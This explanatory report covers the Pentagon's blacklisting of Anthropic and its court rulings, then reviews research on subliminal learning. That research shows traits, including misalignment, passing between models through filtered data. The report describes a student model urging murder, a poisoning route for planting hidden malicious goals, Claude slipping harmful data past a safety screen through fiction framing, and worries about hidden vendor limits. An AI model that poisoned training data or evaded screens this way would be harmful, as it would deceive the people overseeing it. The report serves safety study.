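- On 3 March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two separate laws. The company received notice the next day, but one of the key documents reached it only on 19 March, according to its appeal brief (Anthropic (2026)).

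Hegseth's order to contractors was the broadest of these measures, and the government's lawyers later conceded that no statute allowed it. The negotiations also continued after the designation. On 4 March Michael wrote "I think we are very close here" in an email to Amodei about the latest draft contract.

### The case for each side

The Pentagon argues that Congress and elected leaders should set the limits on what the military may do, because voters can remove them and nobody elected Anthropic. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, Thayer (2026) argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a vendor creates operational uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful uses of a system the military depends on.

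The practical worry is that Claude might fail at a critical moment. By Michael's account, Anthropic's leaders told him in December that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the bans. Few commanders under missile attack would want to make that call. Because Anthropic trains each new version of Claude, it could also build its own limits into the model without telling anyone. A government lawyer raised this possibility at a May hearing, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

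Anthropic agreed that the military makes military decisions, and said it based the bans on what it knew about its product. It did not think Claude was reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. It also thought AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, so a promise to stay within the law protected Americans less than it used to. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

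Anthropic also said it could not carry out the sabotage the Pentagon feared. Once the military has installed a model, it doesn't change, and Anthropic cannot access it, alter it or shut it down. The Pentagon and outside cloud providers test every new version before approving it.

The Pentagon is right that it doesn't have to buy software on terms it dislikes, and Anthropic never disputed this. But this is a much stronger reason to change suppliers than to label the old one a threat. Any company's models could have hidden limits, and the government conceded in Judge Lin's court that Claude was no riskier in this respect than any other "black box" model.

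OpenAI's deal makes the Pentagon's position look weaker still. OpenAI reportedly finalised an agreement for classified networks on 27 February, the day of the deadline. It told The Intercept that the agreement bars mass domestic surveillance and the use of its technology to direct autonomous weapons. If so, the Pentagon accepted limits from OpenAI that look very similar to those it had rejected from Anthropic. Amodei dismissed OpenAI's safeguards as "safety theater" in an internal memo. Outsiders can't easily judge whether he is right, because the government blacked out the whole section on system oversight.

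### Why two courts could disagree

Hegseth had relied on two laws, and challenges under them go to different courts. Anthropic filed both on 9 March.

| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | A law on the Pentagon's national security systems that grew out of concerns in 2010 | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who creates the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
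| What they might do | Sabotage, add malicious functions or otherwise "subvert" a system | Sabotage, add malicious functions, extract data or otherwise "manipulate" a product |
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco, Judge Lin | Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit, three judges |
| Ruling | For Anthropic, 27 August 2026 | For the Pentagon, 2–1, 25 September 2026 |

Judge Lin held that the older law is about secret attacks, such as hidden malicious code. Arguing openly about contract terms is different, and a supplier doesn't become an adversary by being stubborn about them.

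She also found that the Pentagon had skipped safeguards. The law required Hegseth to consider less drastic measures and explain to Congress why they would not work, but he discussed none in his six identical letters to congressional committees. Pentagon rules required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence. Michael wrote it instead, while he was still negotiating with Anthropic. His four-page memo is dated 2 March, one business day after Hegseth announced the result.

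Michael also wrote in the memo that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was behaving "in an increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin treated this as direct evidence that the government was punishing Anthropic for its speech, and ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment.

The D.C. Circuit majority, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, read the 2018 law much more broadly. They took "manipulate" to mean "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control", a definition quoted in CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). On this reading a supplier needs no bad motive, because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it." Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and the Pentagon can't stay on old versions forever. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting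 of Anthropic* (2026) reported that Katsas also gave weight to the risk that overly constrained models could shut down and cause military operations to fail.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She argued that "manipulate" takes its meaning from the words around it, such as "sabotage" and "maliciously", and so covers only subversion by deception. Anthropic had been honest about its restrictions. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same designation.

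Henderson's reading is more convincing. If "manipulate" covers any skilful control of a product, every software company manipulates its product with every update, and the word doesn't distinguish a dangerous supplier from an ordinary one. The text partly supports the majority, because Congress wrote "any person" and attached "maliciously" to only one item in the list. CCIA, a technology trade association, also sided with the dissent, though it had already joined a brief supporting Anthropic.

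The different wording explains only part of the disagreement. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition, so both courts can be right about what counts as a supply chain risk. It is harder to see how both can be right about free speech, since Lin found that the government acted because Anthropic had criticised it in public, while the D.C. Circuit found that the Pentagon acted because Anthropic had refused a contract term.

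Lin had more to consider, because her case included the posts of 27 February, in which Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" and Hegseth accused it of "arrogance and betrayal". But both courts considered Michael's memo, and they drew opposite conclusions about the Pentagon's motive. Lin also held that Anthropic should have had a chance to respond before the designation, while the D.C. Circuit thought the need for speed justified hearing from it afterwards.

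### Where the dispute stood in late 2026

Lin's ruling struck down the first designation, Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. The second designation still keeps Claude out of the Pentagon's information systems, including those its contractors work on.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the panel had given the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that the court would grant it. He pointed to three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit had reversed rulings favouring the executive branch, but three cases are a fairly thin basis for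 a forecast.

On 10 September, Michael told reporters that about 90% of the Pentagon's classified work had moved off Claude and that the rest would follow by the end of the month (Vincent 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The end-of-month date was a forecast, so it doesn't establish that the military has stopped using Claude altogether. Michael also admitted that depending on a single model had been a mistake, regardless of the dispute with Anthropic.

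Trump had meanwhile dealt with part of the original worry more simply. In June he barred vendors from disabling, degrading or modifying a model the military depends on unless the government approves, according to *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (Constantin, 2026). This rule wouldn't expose limits already hidden in a model, but it suggests that the Pentagon had options short of a blacklisting.

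What became of the July 2025 agreement is less clear. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, a case history, reports that the Pentagon cancelled its contracts with Anthropic after the designation. But government lawyers argued before Judge Lin that Anthropic had not yet lost its federal contracts. Anthropic told her that the government's actions could cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue if they stood, and that more than a hundred business customers had asked about them. Her order of 26 March suspended most of the measures, so the forecast was never fully tested.

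### Claude in the Iran war

The United States went to war with Iran on 28 February, the day after Trump told agencies to stop using Claude, but the military kept using it. According to The Intercept, the Wall Street Journal reported in March that US Central Command had used Claude in the bombing campaign, including for "target identification". On 17 March the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said it would take more than a month to begin replacing the Anthropic products in use in Iran operations, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). A slow phase-out makes much more sense for a supplier that is hard to replace than for one that might sabotage a war.

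From what is known, this use probably did not break Anthropic's rules. The policy banned lethal autonomous warfare, and a model that suggests targets for people to approve is not acting autonomously. Many readers of Anthropic's public statements might have assumed that the ban went further. When Bloomberg News asked Amodei whether Claude played a part in a strike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren on the first day of the war, he said he did not know. His answer fits Lin's finding that Anthropic could not see how the military used its models, and it shows how much the two bans relied on the Pentagon's honesty.

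Some critics think Anthropic had undercut its limits long before the war. Sophia Goodfriend, who studies military AI at Cambridge, told The Intercept that companies announced "firm red lines" long after signing contracts to build "autonomous systems". The contracts do list autonomous systems among the areas where the companies would refine their models. But Anthropic's defence policy had contained both bans from the start, and an "autonomous system" could be an unarmed drone. Her argument is stronger on the broader point that Anthropic was helping to develop military tools while relying on a contract to keep them within its limits.

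Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, which studies AI's effects on society, objected to the risk forecasting. She said companies have a conflict of interest when they assess the dangers of their own products and tend to emphasise speculative risks that make those products look powerful. The Pentagon could at least test the models itself before using them.

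## What did the subliminal learning paper find, and how far does the finding reach?

In July 2025, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) showed in *Subliminal Learning* that a model can pick up a trait from training data that contains no visible sign of it. They called this effect subliminal learning. Alex Cloud and Minh Le, who contributed equally, were in Anthropic's Fellows program, which supports outside researchers working on AI safety. Their six co-authors came from Truthful AI (a safety research group), Anthropic, the Alignment Research Center, the Warsaw University of Technology and the University of California, Berkeley.

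### Distillation and filtering

Developers often use distillation, which means training one model, the student, to imitate the outputs of another, the teacher. It is a cheap way to give a small model some of a large model's ability, or to produce training data for the next version of a product. The student can imitate the teacher's faults too, so developers filter the teacher's outputs first. If a teacher writes good maths solutions but sometimes cheats, they delete the solutions in which it cheats and train the student on the rest.

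Cloud and colleagues found that training examples can pass on a fault even when they look clean, so filtering out the examples that display the fault may not be enough to prevent this.

### The owl experiment

The main experiment went like this:

1. The researchers took GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, and gave it standing instructions to love owls. This was the teacher.
2. They asked the teacher to continue lists of numbers. A typical request in this kind of experiment supplies five numbers and asks for up to ten more, of at most three digits each.
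3. They threw away every reply that contained anything except numbers in the right format.
4. They fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on the remaining requests and replies, without the owl instructions. This was the student.
5. They asked the student about its favourite animal, in many different wordings.

The student named owls, the teacher's favourite animal, over 60% of the time, compared with 12% for a control student trained on numbers from a teacher with no favourite, according to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026). The effect also appeared with other animals and with trees. Tan and colleagues reproduced the owl result on GPT-4.1 in *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), using about 30,000 examples.

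Besides the owl-loving teacher, the researchers tried a misaligned one, a model fine-tuned to write insecure code. Such fine-tuning tends to make a model behave badly in conversations unrelated to programming. Scientific American's *Student AIs pick up unexpected traits from teachers through subliminal learning* reports that the researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and 911. The student still became misaligned. When a user said they had had enough of their husband, one student told them to kill him in his sleep. Live Science quoted the answer in its headline, *'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'*.

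The effect also appeared when teachers wrote code or step-by-step reasoning for maths problems. For the reasoning test, the researchers kept only solutions that were correct and showed no sign of misalignment. Students of the misaligned teacher still became misaligned, while students of aligned teachers did not. This test is more realistic than the number lists because developers do train models on filtered reasoning.

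### Was the filter just leaky?

Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy told Scientific American she suspected that traces of the traits had survived the filter. The researchers read many examples by hand and found none. They also asked language models to identify the trait from the data, but the models could not do so reliably. Cloud said that even the model that wrote the numbers couldn't tell which trait they came from better than chance.

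The researchers also put the examples into a model's prompt instead of training on them, and this did not reliably reveal the trait either. If the numbers had contained a message in the ordinary sense, a model reading a long list of them should have had a fair chance of detecting it.

The best evidence came from changing the student model. Numbers from a teacher based on GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, passed the trait to a student based on the same model but not to one based on Qwen2.5, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. A leaked reference to owls in the numbers should have affected any competent model. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o did pass traits to each other, probably because OpenAI had trained both from the same checkpoint (a saved copy of a partly trained model). Hickok's explanation therefore looks wrong for the number experiments. It is harder to rule out for code and reasoning,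 which can carry much more hidden meaning.

### The theorem

The paper also contains a proof about a teacher and a student that begin with identical weights. The proof explains why this shared starting point matters.

Suppose the teacher's parameters change by a small amount d. For a chosen set of inputs, let J be the matrix of each output's sensitivity to each parameter. The teacher's outputs then shift by about Jd. The student's outputs initially differ from the teacher's by about Jd too, and the student trains on those inputs to reduce the square of that difference. Gradient descent, the standard training method, moves the student's parameters in the direction that reduces this squared error fastest, which is JᵀJd.

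The inner product of the two changes shows whether the student moves the teacher's way. It is positive when they point in broadly the same direction and negative when they oppose each other:

d · JᵀJd = (Jd) · (Jd) = |Jd|²

A squared length is never negative, so a small step of imitation can't move the student against the teacher's change, whatever the inputs are. If a small training step gave the teacher its preference for owls, the student's step can't weaken that preference in the student and will usually strengthen it, even if the inputs are lists of numbers.

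For example, suppose a model has two parameters and one output, with J = (1, 2) and d = (1, 0). The teacher's output shifts by Jd = 1. The student moves along JᵀJd = (1, 2), whose inner product with d is 1. The student has followed the teacher, but it has also moved twice as far in the second parameter, which the teacher never changed, as in the first. With J = (0, 2), the teacher's change would not affect the output, and the student would stay where it was. Cloud and colleagues write in their summary that a step "necessarily moves the student toward the teacher", which is slightly too strong for this case.

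If the student starts from different parameters, it has a different J, so the product is no longer a square and can have either sign.

The proof covers only one small training step, while training a large model takes thousands. Zhang and Chen (2026) point out in *Quantum Subliminal Learning* that J changes after each step, so nothing guarantees that the student keeps following the teacher. In their experiments on small networks, transfer rose and then fell as the teacher moved further from its starting parameters. The proof also gives the direction of the effect but not its size, so the effect could be real but negligible. It doesn't directly cover the owl experiment, because a teacher that has only received instructions has the same parameters as the student, so d is zero.

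### Learning digits from noise

The researchers tested the idea on a small network that reads handwritten digits. The network had ten outputs for the digits 0 to 9 and a few extra outputs that meant nothing. They trained the teacher on digits in the usual way. They then trained the student, which started from the same initial parameters as the teacher, only to match the teacher's extra outputs on images unrelated to digits, and it still learned to recognise digits.

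*Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) repeated this 100 times with three extra outputs and images of random noise. Students averaged 55% accuracy, where guessing would give about 10%, but individual runs ranged from 26% to 76%. The component of each training step that affected digit reading was tiny, but it favored digit reading on 78% of steps, and the effect accumulated. When Kitkana and Arora removed this component, accuracy fell to 10%, while the student matched the extra outputs just as well. This is strong evidence that the process in the theorem can continue over many steps, at least in a very small network.

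Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) say in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* that noise helps because it exercises every part of the network. Ordinary data may reveal much less. Zhang and Chen trained a teacher to confuse trousers with sandals, then trained a student to copy only its digit outputs on digit images. A small, simple network picked up about 41% of the teacher's confusion, but networks of the type normally used for images picked up almost none.

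### The *Nature* version

The paper appeared in *Nature* on 15 April 2026, with a ninth author and a new title, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*. The main results stood. In 2025 the researchers had said the effect occurs only when teacher and student share a base model, the model from which both are made. The new abstract also includes base models that are "behaviourally matched". It gives more specific safety advice too, suggesting that evaluators may need to examine where models and training data came from as well as how models behave. The researchers acknowledged that favourite animals are simple traits, and that nobody yet knew how the data transmits them.

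### What carries the trait?

By then other groups had started to work this out. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) gives the most complete account. A steering vector is a fixed direction that pushes a model's behaviour toward some trait when it is added to the model's internal activity. Blank and colleagues calculated the direction in which an instruction such as "You love cats" shifts the teacher's internal activity. Removing that direction while the teacher wrote its numbers prevented nearly all of the transfer, and adding it to a model with no instruction produced numbers that passed on the trait.

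On this account, the push changes the teacher's choice of numbers in small ways that depend on how the model is built. A student built the same way can best reproduce those choices by acquiring the same push, which also gives it a preference for cats. The same push would produce different numbers in a different model. This account also fills the gap in the theorem by treating an instruction as a small change to the model.

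The account's prediction held up quite well across 16 animals. The animals whose direction strongly changed the original model's answers were mostly the ones that student models learned to prefer. The direction had no effect for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs, and students didn't learn to prefer them.

Long and Paulo (2026), in *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, changed a model's stated favourite animal without using a teacher model. They trained models on purely random numbers and excluded certain ones from the training signal, chosen by calculating which would push the model toward a given animal. Their note is preliminary, but the result fits the view that the numbers matter only through their effect on one particular network.

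### Is it an artifact of cheap fine-tuning?

Many people fine-tune with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small add-on to a model instead of all its weights. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that the effect vanished when they trained all the weights, and that it was fragile in other ways. One student trained on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers when the test used the same standing instructions as the training, and in 13% without them. The original model's rate was 9%.

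Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, confirmed part of this. With 25,800 number lists from a cat-loving teacher, a student named cats 3% of the time after full fine-tuning and 87% with the smallest possible add-on. But full fine-tuning did transmit the trait once they supplied far more data, so "artifact" is the wrong word. (They also reported each set-up at the learning rate that gave the strongest transfer, so 87% is close to a worst case.)

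The original GPT-4.1 results, including the headline figure of a student that picks owls 60% of the time, came from OpenAI's fine-tuning service. OpenAI doesn't say how the service works, so outsiders can't tell whether that student was trained with LoRA or full fine-tuning.

### Can traits cross between different models?

Feng and colleagues found weak transfer between different base models using number lists. Stronger claims come from a variant called phantom transfer, where the teacher model answers ordinary questions instead of continuing number lists. For example, a teacher that favors the United Kingdom gives advice on many subjects, and a filter removes every answer that seems to refer to the country. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) cites this work as evidence that transfer between models is possible when the questions are broad.

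In later checks, people and language models could often spot the preference by reading the supposedly clean answers. This suggests that phantom transfer works across models largely because some meaning remained in the answers. Hickok gave the same explanation for a different experiment.

Harm from the meaning of training data and harm from subliminal learning need different remedies. A better filter helps when the meaning is harmful, but changing the student model does not. Better filtering does almost nothing to stop subliminal learning, though a student with a different base model is usually safe from it. Filters also have trouble catching harmful meaning. In October 2026, Anthropic's Balcells Obeso and colleagues reported in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* that they had told Claude to write data that would make a small model misaligned. Given enough attempts, Claude got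 such data past a safety screen, mostly by writing it as fiction and role-play.

### Defences

Results conflict on whether rewording the data prevents subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) lists paraphrasing among the small changes that destroy the signal. In *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026) reworded the prompts in maths data, but the trait often still got through.

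Tan and colleagues mentioned owls in the instructions during training, and the student model did not develop a general preference for them. Presumably the instruction already accounts for the unusual numbers, so training does not need to change the model. This is easy to do, but the developer has to know about the owl preference beforehand.

Yanagisawa and colleagues' own method, liminal training, doesn't require that. It penalises the student for departing from its original predictions, heavily at first and then less and less. In tests on maths reasoning with five small models, it cut the average rise in the target animal's probability from 3.3 percentage points to 0.9, and the students kept nearly all their improvement at maths (22 points instead of 23). But the transfer was small to begin with. When Kitkana and Arora tried the method on the digit network, accuracy fell only from 55% to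 49%.

Feng and colleagues found that holding a student close to its original state usually made transfer stronger, which seems to conflict with this approach. The results may differ because liminal training restricts the student's predictions on the data that carries the signal, while most of Feng and colleagues' methods restrict its weights. No one has shown that this is the reason, and a developer who picks the wrong kind of restraint could make transfer stronger.

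Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, try to find a trait nobody has named. They have one teacher write data for several different tasks, train a separate student on each, and look for a change that all the students share. If three students move by 1.1, 1.1 and 0.8 along the owl direction, and by 2, 8 and 5 along a direction for maths skill, the average is 1 for owls and 5 for maths. But the method divides each average by the variance of the students' movements, which gives 50 for owls and less than 1 for maths, so the owl direction stands out. A developer can then exaggerate the shared change to see what it does, and remove it if it's unwelcome.

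The method recovered animal preferences in a small Qwen model with little loss of ability. It returns a direction even when there's no trait to find, so a person still has to interpret the result. It also needs several datasets from the same teacher. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues, 2026) reports a method that needs only one trained student and identified the trait in nearly every case.

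### How much does it matter in practice?

Cloud told Brodsky, in *AI models are picking up hidden habits from each other*, that developers need to worry about only a limited number of settings because subliminal learning requires a shared base model. That's fair, but one of those settings is very common, in which a company uses its current model to write or correct training data for another version built on the same base. If the current model has learned to cheat on tests, deleting the cheating examples may not stop the new version from learning to cheat. The risk is much lower for a company that distils a large model into a small one with a separate origin.

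Deliberate attacks are also possible. Oskar Hollinsworth, who reviewed the paper for *Nature*, told Live Science that an attacker could give a model a hidden malicious goal, have it write useful training data, and publish the data for others who fine-tune the same base model. Popular open models would be the natural targets because many people fine-tune them, often with LoRA, where the effect is strongest. Hollinsworth thought that at the largest companies, accidents were more likely than misuse.

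There is still little evidence of serious harm. Most follow-up work tested whether a preference for a particular animal transfers in small open models. Blank and colleagues' results suggest that a trait transfers only if a single direction in the model captures it, and nobody has shown that a single direction captures something as complicated as behaving well only when observed. Cloud and colleagues were especially worried about that behaviour transferring, because ordinary tests of the student model would miss it.

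For now, the easiest precaution is for developers to record which model wrote which data, and to avoid a teacher with the same base model as the student if they have any doubt about the teacher. A regulator could learn from what signatories of the EU code report about their synthetic data that the two models share a base, but not whether the teacher had bad traits to pass on.
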